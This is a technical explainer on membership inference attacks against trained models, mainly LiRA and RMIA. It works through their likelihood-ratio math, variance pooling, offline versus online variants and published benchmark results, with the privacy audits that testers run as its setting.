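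RMIA's performance also depends on the reference models' architecture. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used a Wide ResNet as the target throughout and varied the architecture of the reference models, with one IN and one OUT model. Every attack performed best when the target and reference architectures were similar. When they differed, RMIA still outperformed the other attacks, and its lead in AUC grew by up to three points.

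Later work shows that an architecture mismatch can do more harm. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues found that replacing a ResNet50 with a VGG16, an older design, had little effect on their attacks, but replacing it with MobileNetV2, a compact network built for phones, weakened them noticeably. Pradhan and colleagues report a far greater loss in transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network already trained on a large public dataset and adapts it to a small private one. When the target and the reference models started from different pretrained networks, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell by nearly 93%. In these tests only the last layer was trained on the private data, so the rest of the network, which turns an image into the features that the last layer uses, was completely different in the target and the reference models. This may be why the loss was so much larger than in the earlier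 experiments.

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested attacks in which the attacker guesses several details of the target model's training setup wrong at once, using models that classify records linked in a network. The reference models had a different architecture and optimiser from the target's, and trained on 50% of the data when the target had trained on 35%. Every attack became weaker, but the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

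### Why good accuracy is the wrong goal

Even with the right architecture, the tester may not know the target's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Pradhan and colleagues found that choosing the settings that make the reference models most accurate works badly, even though the target's developer probably chose settings the same way. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR was only a quarter of what it was when the tester knew the target's settings.

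Two models can be equally accurate and still give very different probabilities. Jebreel and Sánchez trained CIFAR-10 models with two recipes, the second of which used stronger measures against overfitting, including more augmentation:

| Recipe | Test accuracy | Average training loss | Average test loss | Test loss ÷ training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0032 | 0.227 | 71 |
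| Stronger measures | 94.1% | 0.135 | 0.254 | 1.9 |

Suppose the tester trains the reference models with the standard recipe, but the target was trained with the stronger measures. For a record with the average loss in each case, the rescaled logit would be about 5.7 in the IN models, about 1.4 in the OUT models and, if the record is a member, about 1.9 in the target. The test would then classify a typical member as a non-member, even though the target and the reference models have almost the same accuracy.

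Pradhan and colleagues instead choose the settings that make the reference models' outputs most like the target's. For each candidate setting, they train a reference model and collect its scores on its training records, along with the target's scores on the same records. They summarise each set of scores by its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

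KL = ½ × [(μ_ref − μ_target)²/σ_ref² + σ_target²/σ_ref² − log(σ_target²/σ_ref²) − 1]

The tester chooses the candidate setting with the lowest average divergence. If the target's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a candidate with a mean of 5.5 and the same standard deviation has a divergence of 0.03, while one with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 has a divergence of 1.0. With this method, LiRA did almost as well as when the tester knew the target's settings, so keeping them secret gave the target little protection.

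Searching for the training settings adds training runs. With 128 reference models and 20 trials per search, tuning every model for accuracy takes 128 × 20 = 2,560 runs. Matching the outputs takes fewer, because the tester needs to search on only some of the datasets. In the reported tests, 16 candidate settings were enough. The searches then take 16 × 20 = 320 runs and completing the set of reference models takes 127 more, for a total of 447, compared with 128 when the settings are known.

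### Signs of a poor match

A mismatch can also produce false positives. Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier work in which even mild differences between the reference models and the target shifted the scores and raised the FPR, which makes it harder to carry a threshold over from one to the other. The tester should therefore look for these signs before relying on a score:

- On records that cannot be members, such as photographs taken after the target was trained, the target's rescaled logits are consistently higher or lower than the OUT models'. To check, standardise them against the OUT models, as Jälkö and colleagues do. The results should average about 0. If they average 0.8 instead, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1% will give about 1.1%.
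- The target's average loss on new records is outside the range of the reference models' losses, even if its accuracy is similar.
- The ratio of test loss to training loss is very different in the target and the reference models. Only someone who knows the training data can check this.
- Mirroring or shifting an image changes the target's output much more, or much less, than it changes the reference models' outputs. This suggests that the augmentation was different.
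- The divergence between the target's scores and a reference model's is much larger than the divergence between two reference models, when all of them are scored on the same new records.

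## Computing the LiRA score: a likelihood ratio between two normal distributions

Once the tester has trained the reference models, computing a LiRA score takes only queries and a little arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues derived the arithmetic from hypothesis testing, the theory of choosing between two explanations of the same observation.

### Two explanations of one model

If the target's type of model were trained many times, each time on a fresh random training set with record x added, the resulting models would differ slightly because the other data and the random steps of training would vary. Q_in is the distribution of these models, and Q_out is the distribution of models trained in the same way but without x. The tester has one model, f, and must decide which distribution it came from.

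By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, no test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than the one that flags the record whenever the likelihood ratio

Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

is above a threshold. A small example shows why. Suppose the tester sees only whether the model's output on the record is low, medium or high:

| Output | Chance for a non-member | Chance for a member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
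| Low | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Medium | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| High | 1% | 30% | 30 |

A tester who accepts an FPR of 1% can flag every high output and catch 30% of members. Flagging one in nine medium outputs would also give an FPR of 1%, but it would catch only 3.3% of members. The tester catches the most members by flagging the outputs with the highest likelihood ratio first and continuing in descending order until the FPR reaches the allowed limit.

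Computing p(f | Q_in) is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore represent the model by its loss on x and compare the distributions of that loss among IN and OUT models. The lemma then guarantees only that no other test based on that loss alone does better.

It is not obvious how much this gives up. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, relies on a 2019 analysis by Sablayrolles and colleagues, in which the best possible test depends on the model only through its loss. That analysis makes simplifying assumptions about training, but one experiment suggests a similar conclusion. When Carlini and colleagues gave the tester access to the weights and added the size of the model's gradient on the record (how strongly training on it would change the weights), the AUC rose but the TPR at low FPRs did not.

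In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat the output available to an attacker as depending on how much the model's owner reveals. An attacker learns most from the probabilities of all labels and less from the correct label's probability alone, which is the only one LiRA uses.

### Why LiRA rescales the probability

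The tester must now estimate the distribution of one number from only a few hundred models. The most direct method is to count the OUT models whose output is at least as high as the target's. With 128 OUT models, the smallest nonzero share is 1/128, or about 0.8%, so counting can't support an FPR of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues point out this limit in a similar attack that Ye and colleagues published at about the same time. They also criticise the method of Long and colleagues, which extends the observed distribution with flexible curves that can be very inaccurate beyond the data.

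LiRA instead fits a normal distribution, which needs only a mean and a variance and gives a probability for outputs more extreme than any the tester has observed. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is about 3.1 standard deviations above the OUT mean, beyond which 128 OUT models would produce 0.13 outputs on average. The result depends on the shape of the curve where there are hardly any data. Zhu and colleagues describe the normal distribution as an assumption made to get a practical algorithm.

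It would be a poor assumption for probabilities or losses. The table gives the same output on all three scales.

| Probability p of the correct label | Loss, −log(p) | Rescaled logit, log(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00010 | 9.2 |

A well-trained model's probabilities cluster near their upper limit of 1. Its losses cluster near zero, with a long tail of larger values. The rescaled logit has no limit in either direction, and it spreads out these clustered values. Between p = 0.99 and p = 0.9999, the loss changes by only 0.01, but the rescaled logit doubles. Carlini and colleagues drew histograms on all three scales, and only the rescaled logits looked approximately normal.

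The rescaled logit also has a simple meaning inside the network. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each label and then converts the scores to probabilities. If y is the correct label,

rescaled logit = z_y − log(sum of e^z over all the other labels)

The second term is close to the highest of the other labels' scores, so the rescaled logit is roughly the difference between the correct label's score, z_y, and that highest score. A tester who can read the raw scores can compute this difference directly, which works about as well.

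The way a program computes the rescaled logit also matters. Two formulas are equal on paper:

- Unstable: log(p) − log(1 − p)
- Stable: log(p) − log(sum of the other labels' probabilities)

Suppose the other labels' probabilities add up to 0.000000005. The rescaled logit is then about 19.1, but in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, p rounds to exactly 1, so 1 − p is 0 and its logarithm is undefined. The stable formula avoids this because computers store very small numbers accurately. It needs the probabilities of all labels, and Carlini and colleagues also add a tiny constant inside each logarithm. The methods they compared for computing the score all had AUCs between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

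### The score, line by line

For one record, the online test goes like this:

1. Query every reference model on the record and convert each output to a rescaled logit.
2. Put the outputs of the IN models in one list and those of the OUT models in another.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each list: μ_in and σ_in, μ_out and σ_out.
4. Query the target model and convert its output to a rescaled logit, φ.
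5. Divide the height of the IN normal curve at φ by the height of the OUT curve at φ.

In practice the tester takes the logarithm of that ratio, because a normal curve's height 40 standard deviations from its mean is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The log-ratio is

log Λ = (φ − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (φ − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²) + log(σ_out / σ_in)

The first term raises the score when the target's output is far from the OUT models' outputs, and the second lowers it when the output is far from the IN models' outputs. The last term corrects for the higher peak of a narrower normal curve. A positive log-ratio means the target's output is more typical of members than of non-members.

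If both groups have the same standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to

log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out)/σ² × (φ − (μ_in + μ_out)/2)

The score then depends on how far the output lies above the midpoint between the two means, multiplied by how much membership should affect the output for this record. Sablayrolles and colleagues had already used a threshold near that midpoint in 2019, applied to the loss. Their score has no multiplier, so it gives all records the same weight, however much membership affects them.

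### One output, two verdicts

Suppose the target gives a rescaled logit of 5.5 on each of two records. That is a probability of 0.996 and a loss of 0.004, so a single loss threshold would have to treat the records alike. The reference models show that they are very different:

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| OUT mean, standard deviation | 2, 1.5 | 5.5, 1 |
| IN mean, standard deviation | 6, 1 | 6.5, 1 |
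| Log-ratio | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 0.61 |
| Chance of an output this high from an OUT model | 0.01 | 0.5 |

For record A, the log-ratio is 3.5²/(2 × 1.5²) − 0.5²/(2 × 1²) + log(1.5/1) = 2.72 − 0.13 + 0.41 = 3.0. OUT models typically give its correct label a probability of 0.88, so 0.996 would be unusual for a non-member but typical for a member. For record B, which is an easy record, the log-ratio is 0 − 1/2 + 0 = −0.5, because 0.996 is exactly what OUT models give on average and slightly low for an IN model.

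A likelihood ratio of 20 means that the output is 20 times as likely under the IN curve as under the OUT curve. In the membership game, where a fair coin decides membership, this gives a 95% chance that record A is a member. If the fitted curves are right, a non-member reaches a ratio of 20 or more at most one time in 20. When record A is not a member, it does so about one time in 100.

When the IN and OUT curves have different spreads, a more confident prediction can lower the score. Record A's IN curve is narrower than its OUT curve, so its log-ratio peaks at an output of 9.2 and then declines. Above about 14.2 the log-ratio is negative, so an extremely confident prediction counts as evidence that record A was not in the training data. That far from both means, the result depends entirely on the assumption that the two curves are normal.

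### Pooled variance with fewer than 64 models

Standard deviations are harder to estimate than means. With eight reference models, each record has four IN and four OUT outputs. If the outputs are normally distributed, about one record in twenty will have an estimated OUT standard deviation that is a third of the true value or less. If such a record is a non-member and its output is one true standard deviation above the OUT mean, the output will appear to be at least three standard deviations above it, and the test may confidently flag the record as a member. With 32 outputs per group, about one record in twenty will have an estimate that is four-fifths of the true value or less.

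Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a pooled variance when there are fewer than 64 models. The tester still computes the means separately for each record, but uses the same two variances for all records, an IN variance computed from the outputs of all members and an OUT variance computed from the outputs of all non-members. With the fewest models, pooling improved the TPR at low FPRs by orders of magnitude, and with as few as 16 models it did nearly as well as their best attack. Pooling was also the better choice in the attack on published models, where each image had only 43 OUT models.

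With many models, pooling discards useful information about which records have unstable outputs. With 1,024 models, pooling lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 8.4% to 7.9%. This small loss suggests that most of LiRA's advantage comes from the separate means.

Brännvall shows why a rough pooled variance can be good enough. If every record has the same variance for both IN and OUT, the value of that variance doesn't affect how the test ranks the records. The ranking depends only on the gap between the means multiplied by the output's signed distance from their midpoint. This product is 4 × 1.5 = 6 for record A and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for record B, so the verdicts stay the same.

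The released LiRA code switches from pooled to separate variances when each group has about 32 models. Brännvall objects that this switch changes the attack's behaviour abruptly, and that neither setting combines a record's own data with the pooled estimate. Bayesian methods can blend the two gradually.

### Querying altered copies

If the target was trained with data augmentation, LiRA can also query mirrored and shifted copies of each picture. Each copy gets its own IN and OUT means, but all copies of a picture share one IN variance and one OUT variance. The tester adds the log-ratios of the copies.

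Carlini and colleagues measured the benefit on CIFAR-10, where mirroring and shifts of up to four pixels in each direction give 162 possible versions of a picture.

| Versions queried | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original only) | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (original and mirror image) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 18 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Including the mirror image gives most of the gain and only doubles the number of queries. Summing the log-ratios treats the copies as independent evidence, but they aren't independent, because a model that fits a picture well usually fits its mirror image well too. If 18 copies each have a log-ratio of 1, the total is 18, or a likelihood ratio of about 66 million, which greatly overstates the evidence. The tester can still use the total to rank records, but can't read it as odds.

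Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Canary in a Coalmine*, went further and designed the queries. They adjust the pixels of the tested picture so that IN and OUT models react to it as differently as possible. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values and the tester has at most a few hundred reference models, so the altered picture can easily separate those models and no others. To prevent this, they use a few randomly chosen reference models at each step and allow only small changes to the original picture. On CIFAR-10, the online test's TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 17.8% to 22.0%. Black-box queries can therefore reveal more than the model's output on the record itself, although the improvement is modest for the extra work.

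### The 2021 results

Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models to compare LiRA with earlier attacks on the same models. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of text, into a million sentences and trained a small GPT-2 language model on half of them for 20 passes. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (loss threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
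| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | not tested |
| Watson and colleagues | 1.3% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | not tested |
| LiRA, online | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On pictures, LiRA found almost four times as many members as the next best attack, but its lead on text was small. The tenfold improvement claimed in the paper holds on pictures at an FPR of 0.001%, where LiRA's TPR was 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100, and no earlier attack reached 1%. But that FPR corresponds to only two or three false positives in the whole evaluation, so the size of LiRA's lead at that FPR is uncertain.

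LiRA's success also varied widely between target models. Models that overfitted more were generally easier to attack, but the attack's TPR differed a hundredfold between some CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy. More accurate models tended to be more vulnerable. Zhu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Overconfidence helps the attacker, but when the labels are inherently uncertain or the training data are scarce, a model spreads its probabilities more evenly across classes for both members and non-members, which makes them harder to tell apart.

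To see which records are most exposed, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures to CIFAR-10's training data and measured the distance

d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

Record A above has a d of 1.6, and record B has a d of 0.5. For ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, d was close to 0. It was higher for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object, higher still for CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels, and highest for CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. A model can give a high probability to a wrong label only if it has trained on that picture with that label, so its output reveals membership clearly.

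### What each component adds

LiRA combines several ideas, some of them from earlier attacks. Carlini and colleagues added these ideas one at a time to the loss-threshold attack and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% after each step. The offline columns use only OUT models.

| Test so far | CIFAR-10, offline | CIFAR-10, online | CIFAR-100, offline | CIFAR-100, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
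| + a threshold for each record | 1.3% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| + rescaled logit | 4.7% | 1.9% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| + normal distributions | 4.7% | 5.6% | 18.9% | 24.1% |
| + altered copies | 7.1% | 8.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% |

Comparing each record with reference models is essential. Without this comparison, the rescaled logit and altered copies together raised the TPR only from 0.0% to 0.1%.

The rescaled logit and the normal distributions work best together in the online test. On CIFAR-100, the rescaled logit alone lowered the online TPR from 7.4% to 2.8%, but adding the normal distributions then raised it to 24.1%. This is probably because the rescaled logit magnifies differences between very confident outputs. Unless the test accounts for each record's spread, records whose outputs vary widely get extreme scores, whether or not they are members. Carlini and colleagues report that fitting normal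 distributions without the rescaled logit also often made the attack worse.

The order of importance was different on text. Setting a separate threshold for each record raised the TPR from 0.1% to 1.0%, using the rescaled logit added nothing, and fitting normal distributions raised it further to 1.4%.

### The offline score

An offline tester has no IN models and so no IN curve. Carlini and colleagues replace the likelihood ratio with a one-sided test, which asks how unusual the target's output would be for a non-member:

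offline score = Φ((φ − μ_out)/σ_out)

Φ means the same as before, so the score is the share of OUT models expected to give a lower output than the target's. Subtracting the score from 1 gives the tail probability, which is 0.01 for record A and 0.5 for record B. The offline and online tests agree in this example.

Some later papers write the offline score in a misleading way. Wen and colleagues and *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) both give it as 1 − p(φ), where p is the height of the OUT curve at the target's output. Taken literally, this formula also gives a high score to an output far below the OUT mean. With a standard deviation of 1, an output three standard deviations below the mean would score 0.996, although such a low output suggests, if anything, that the record is not a member. Implementations should use the one-sided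 version.

### How much weaker is the offline test?

Carlini and colleagues put the loss of TPR at no more than 20%, but later experiments found larger losses.

| Experiment | Data | Measure | Online | Offline | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 8.4% | 7.1% | 15% |
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 27.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
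| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | TPR at 1% FPR | 17.8% | 9.9% | 45% |
| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | TPR at 1% FPR | 53.9% | 42.0% | 22% |
| Zarifzadeh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.01% FPR | 3.4% | 1.4% | 60% |
| Zarifzadeh and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.01% FPR | 10.9% | 2.5% | 77% |

The AUC fell even more strikingly when LiRA was run offline. In the tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it was 72.0% online and 55.2% offline, which is below the 58.2% of a simple loss threshold that needs no reference models. Wen and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 74.4% to 55.4%. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues used altered copies of each example to go from 1 query to 50, the offline AUC fell from 56.1% to 55.0%, although the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% rose from 0.46% to 1.52%.

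Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original LiRA code, but they don't identify the cause of the discrepancy. The experiments measure success at different FPRs, so the percentages are not directly comparable. They also differ in the number of models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues gave the online test 127 IN models in addition to the 127 OUT models that both tests used, whereas the original claim compares tests with the same total number of models. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because LiRA gains little from using more than 64 models.

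*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) trained 512 models and found that offline LiRA was the weakest attack in every experiment, though it ran much faster than the online version. An auditor should therefore not count on the original 20% figure.

The dispute also affects how to read claims that a new attack beats LiRA. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* compares its attack with offline LiRA in its main experiments, on the grounds that ordinary attackers can't train 128 IN models for every record. This is reasonable for judging threats from outsiders, but beating offline LiRA is weak evidence that an attack would also beat the online test, which an auditor inside the company can run.

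### What the test loses without IN models

For a single record whose IN and OUT outputs have the same spread, the IN models don't improve the test. A higher output always means a higher likelihood ratio, so the online and offline tests flag the same outputs at the same FPR. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) analyses this case mathematically, assuming unlimited reference models, and gets similar results for the two tests.

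The offline test loses power when it compares different records. Suppose the target gives an output of 2 on two records, both with an OUT mean of 0 and with IN and OUT standard deviations of 1. The tail probability is 2.3% for each, so the offline test can't distinguish them. If the first record's IN mean is also 2, the likelihood ratio is 7.4 in favour of membership. If the second record's IN mean is 6, a member should have scored far higher, and the ratio is about 400 to 1 against membership.

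A simple calculation shows how much this might lower the TPR. Suppose membership raises the output by 4 standard deviations for 5% of records and by only 0.1 for the rest. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline test allows the same rate of false positives on every record and catches 4.2% of members. The online test allows nearly all its false positives on the 5% of records with the larger increase, where doing so catches the most members, and its TPR is 4.9%. The offline TPR is 13% lower, which is in line with the original claim but far from the losses that others measured.

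Differences in spread may account for more. Training on a record often makes a model's output on it more consistent, and Brännvall notes that these differences in variance carry a strong membership signal. Suppose a record's OUT models have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, while its IN models have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. An output of 6 is typical of a member, with a likelihood ratio of 3.2. An output of 9 is unusually high for a member, with a ratio of 0.08. The offline test wrongly treats the output of 9 as stronger evidence of membership, because its tail probability is 9%, compared with 37% for the output of 6.

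## Computing the RMIA score: comparing a record with population records

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed RMIA for testers who can train only a few reference models. Even without IN models, RMIA estimates how the target would respond to a record if that record were a member, which offline LiRA does not do. It needs only an average from the reference models, whereas LiRA needs a fitted curve. RMIA then compares the record's result with those of other records from the same population.

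### A more specific null hypothesis

LiRA's null hypothesis is that the target trained without record x. If so, some other record from the population took its place in the training set. RMIA considers each possible replacement, z, separately:

LR(x, z) = Pr(θ | x) / Pr(θ | z)

Here θ is the target model, and Pr(θ | x) is the probability that training produces θ when the training set contains x and the other records are drawn at random from the population. A ratio of 3 means that training is three times as likely to produce θ with x in the training set as with z in its place.

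A single comparison is weak evidence that x is a member, because z may be a picture that the target model happens to classify badly. RMIA therefore compares x with many population records and flags it only if x beats a large enough share of them.

### Deriving the ratio with Bayes' rule

Pr(θ | x) is as hard to compute as LiRA's original likelihoods, but Bayes' rule turns it into something the tester can estimate:

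Pr(θ | x) = Pr(x | θ) × Pr(θ) / Pr(x)

The same holds for z, and Pr(θ) cancels when one is divided by the other:

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)]

Pr(x | θ) is the probability the target gives to the record's correct label. Pr(x) is the average of that probability over all the models that training could have produced. Despite the notation, Pr(x) does not measure how common such a picture is in the population. The tester estimates Pr(x) from the reference models, half of which should have trained on x.

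Each bracket is a ratio for one record, R(x) or R(z). The ratio is above 1 if the target gives the correct label more probability than a typical model does. The logarithm of R(x) is close to Watson and colleagues' difficulty-calibrated score, but RMIA averages probabilities instead of losses and includes IN models in the average.

RMIA uses the probability directly, without LiRA's rescaling. Zarifzadeh and colleagues tried four ways of turning a network's raw scores into probabilities, and the AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 68.6% to 69.2%, so the ordinary probabilities are good enough.

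### The score

The RMIA score is the share of population records that x beats by at least a factor γ (gamma):

score(x) = share of population records z for which R(x) / R(z) ≥ γ

The tester sets γ to 1 or more, and flags x as a member if its score is at least β (beta). The whole test goes like this:

1. Choose population records that the target did not train on. Query the target and the reference models on each one and compute R(z).
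2. Query the reference models on x and compute Pr(x). Online, this is the average over equal numbers of IN and OUT models. Offline, it is the OUT average with the correction described below.
3. Query the target on x and divide the result by Pr(x) to get R(x).
4. Count the share of population records for which R(x)/R(z) is at least γ.
5. Flag x if the share is at least β.

The tester does step 1 only once for each target. After that, each new record needs only its own queries.

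### Estimating Pr(x) without IN models

The average over OUT models alone is too low, because training on a record usually raises the probability of its correct label. RMIA assumes that training on the record shrinks the gap between that probability and 1 to a fixed fraction, a:

1 − Pr_IN(x) = a × (1 − Pr_OUT(x))

Averaging the IN and OUT probabilities then gives

Pr(x) = ((1 + a) × Pr_OUT(x) + (1 − a)) / 2

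Setting a = 1 applies no correction, and setting a = 0 amounts to assuming that every IN model gives the correct label a probability of 1.

Suppose the target gives record x a probability of 0.95, the OUT models average 0.40, and a is 0.3. The gap of 0.60 shrinks to 0.18, so the estimated IN probability is 0.82. Pr(x) is the average of 0.40 and 0.82, which is 0.61, and R(x) is 0.95/0.61 = 1.56. The tester compares this with four population records:

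| Population record | Target's probability | Pr(z) | R(z) | R(x)/R(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.04 |

At γ = 1, x beats all four records and scores 1.0, but at γ = 2 it beats only the third and scores 0.25. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing γ.

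The correction matters most for hard records. In the earlier example of a false positive from difficulty calibration, a non-member had an average loss of 3.0 over the OUT models and 1.5 on the target model, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.22. The table compares the non-member's ratio with that of record x.

| a | R for the hard non-member | R for record x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 4.4 | 2.4 |
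| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 1.36 |

Without the correction, the hard non-member looks much more like a member than x does. The correction reverses this order, because a member should have reached a probability far higher than 0.22.

The tester can choose *a* without training any new models. They pick two existing reference models, treat one as a temporary target, and attack it with the other using different values of *a*. Since the tester knows what the temporary target was trained on, they can measure which value gives the highest AUC. A tester with only one reference model can attack that model and use the real target as the reference. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that the best value hardly depends on which models the tester picks. A tester who cares about low FPRs could instead choose *a* by the TPR at a low FPR, although that measure is noisier.

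The best values were 0.2 for shopping records, 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, 0.6 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet, where the correction didn't help. The best value for CINIC-10 rose from 0.3 to 1 when the models were trained on 45,000 images instead of 25,000, with a longer training recipe and ordinary probabilities. A value chosen for one audit may therefore not suit another, even on the same dataset.

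A rough choice of a is often enough. On CIFAR-10 with 127 OUT models, the AUC changed little for a below 0.5 and fell by up to 5.5% as a approached 1. Even a = 0 did considerably better than no correction.

Implementers should also check how they compute Pr(z). The published pseudocode takes a plain average over all the reference models, assuming that half of them were trained on z, and applies the correction only to x. But the paper's main text says the same process applies to both x and z. If all the models are OUT models for z as well, the plain average is too low, so R(z) is too high and x beats too few population records.

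### How many population records?

Zarifzadeh and colleagues varied the number of population records on CIFAR-10, with one query per record. They ran the online test with 254 reference models and the offline test with a single OUT model.

| Population records | AUC, 254 models | TPR at 0.01% FPR, 254 models | AUC, 1 model | TPR at 0.01% FPR, 1 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58.7% | 1.32% | 58.9% | 0% |
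| 250 | 64.9% | 2.23% | 63.3% | 0.29% |
| 2,500 | 68.3% | 2.26% | 65.1% | 0.31% |
| 25,000 | 69.2% | 2.26% | 65.5% | 0.61% |

With 254 models, RMIA did nearly as well with 2,500 population records as with 25,000, and 250 were enough to reach almost the full TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. With one model, increasing the population records from 2,500 to 25,000 doubled the TPR, but it was still very low.

The low AUC with 25 records is probably due to ties. At γ = 2, which these experiments used, a record with a ratio of 1.1 beats only population records with ratios of 0.55 or less. If 4% of the population has such low ratios, a sample of 25 contains one of them on average. Most tested records then score 0, 1/25 or 2/25, and the test can't rank records with equal scores. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also found RMIA unstable with 25 population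 records, and weaker than LiRA at low FPRs.

By default, the experiments use all the non-members of the target, apart from the record being tested, as population records. This favors the tester. An auditor inside the company knows which records are non-members, but an outsider has to draw from the population and accept that a few may be members. This does little harm if the population is much larger than the training set.

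### What gamma changes

The condition R(x)/R(z) ≥ γ is the same as R(z) ≤ R(x)/γ. The score is therefore the share of population records whose ratio is at most R(x)/γ, so a record with a higher ratio can't get a lower score. Changing γ can create or break ties between records, but it can't reverse their order.

This explains most of what Zarifzadeh and colleagues observed. The AUC and the TPR at low FPRs stayed about the same as γ rose, as long as they lowered β to match. Performance dropped only when γ was so high that records passed the comparison with hardly any population records, which left most scores tied near zero. They chose γ = 2 because it gave a slightly higher TPR at low FPRs.

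Niu and colleagues, by contrast, found that RMIA's TPR at zero FPR on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to γ, and that at γ = 1 it was lower than LiRA's. Ties at the maximum score may explain this. When the population records are all the other non-members, the non-member with the highest ratio beats every one of them at γ = 1 and scores 1.0. No member can score higher, so the TPR at zero FPR is 0%, however well the ratios separate members from non-members. At γ = 2, the same non-member beats only part of the population, so members with higher ratios can score above it.

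### Why the threshold fixes the FPR at gamma 1

Setting γ to 1 has an advantage: the tester can read the FPR from the threshold. The score is then the record's percentile among the population records. A non-member from the same population is equally likely to land at any percentile, so about 1% of non-members score 0.99 or more. In general,

FPR ≈ 1 − β

LiRA's thresholds have no such simple meaning. The rule also fails for RMIA at γ = 2, so the tester has to find the threshold by scoring known non-members.

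The number of population records limits how low an FPR the tester can set this way. With m population records, a non-member has a 1/(m + 1) chance of beating them all, even if nothing about it is unusual. That chance is 3.8% for 25 records, 0.04% for 2,500 and 0.004% for 25,000.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues plotted the FPR against β and found that it closely followed 1 − β. However, they used the same non-members as population records and to measure the FPR. Ranking a group against itself always spreads its members evenly over the percentiles, so the agreement was almost guaranteed. In a real audit, the FPR follows 1 − β only if the population records resemble the non-members being tested and the tester computes R in the same way for both. Like any pooled FPR, it is also only an average over records.

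### Voting over altered copies

Like LiRA, RMIA can query mirrored and shifted copies of a picture. It compares each copy of x with z separately, and x beats z if more than half of its copies do. With 18 copies, that means at least ten. If z has only one ratio, this is roughly the same as replacing R(x) with the median ratio of the copies. Using a majority avoids a problem in LiRA, which adds up log-ratios as though the copies were independent.

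| Queries per record | Online AUC | Online TPR at 0.01% FPR | Offline AUC | Offline TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 2.26% | 68.7% | 2.42% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 3.69% | 71.1% | 3.64% |
| 18 | 72.3% | 4.31% | 71.7% | 4.18% |
| 50 | 72.5% | 4.47% | 72.0% | 4.39% |

As with LiRA, the second query brings the largest gain. RMIA improves almost as much offline as online, whereas offline LiRA's AUC fell when it used more copies.

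Niu and colleagues compared ways of combining the copies in their own pairwise test. Averaging gave an AUC of 72.5%, and voting gave 71.7%. The TPR at an FPR of 0.01% was practically the same, at 4.45% for averaging and 4.49% for voting. Averaging is also simpler to program.

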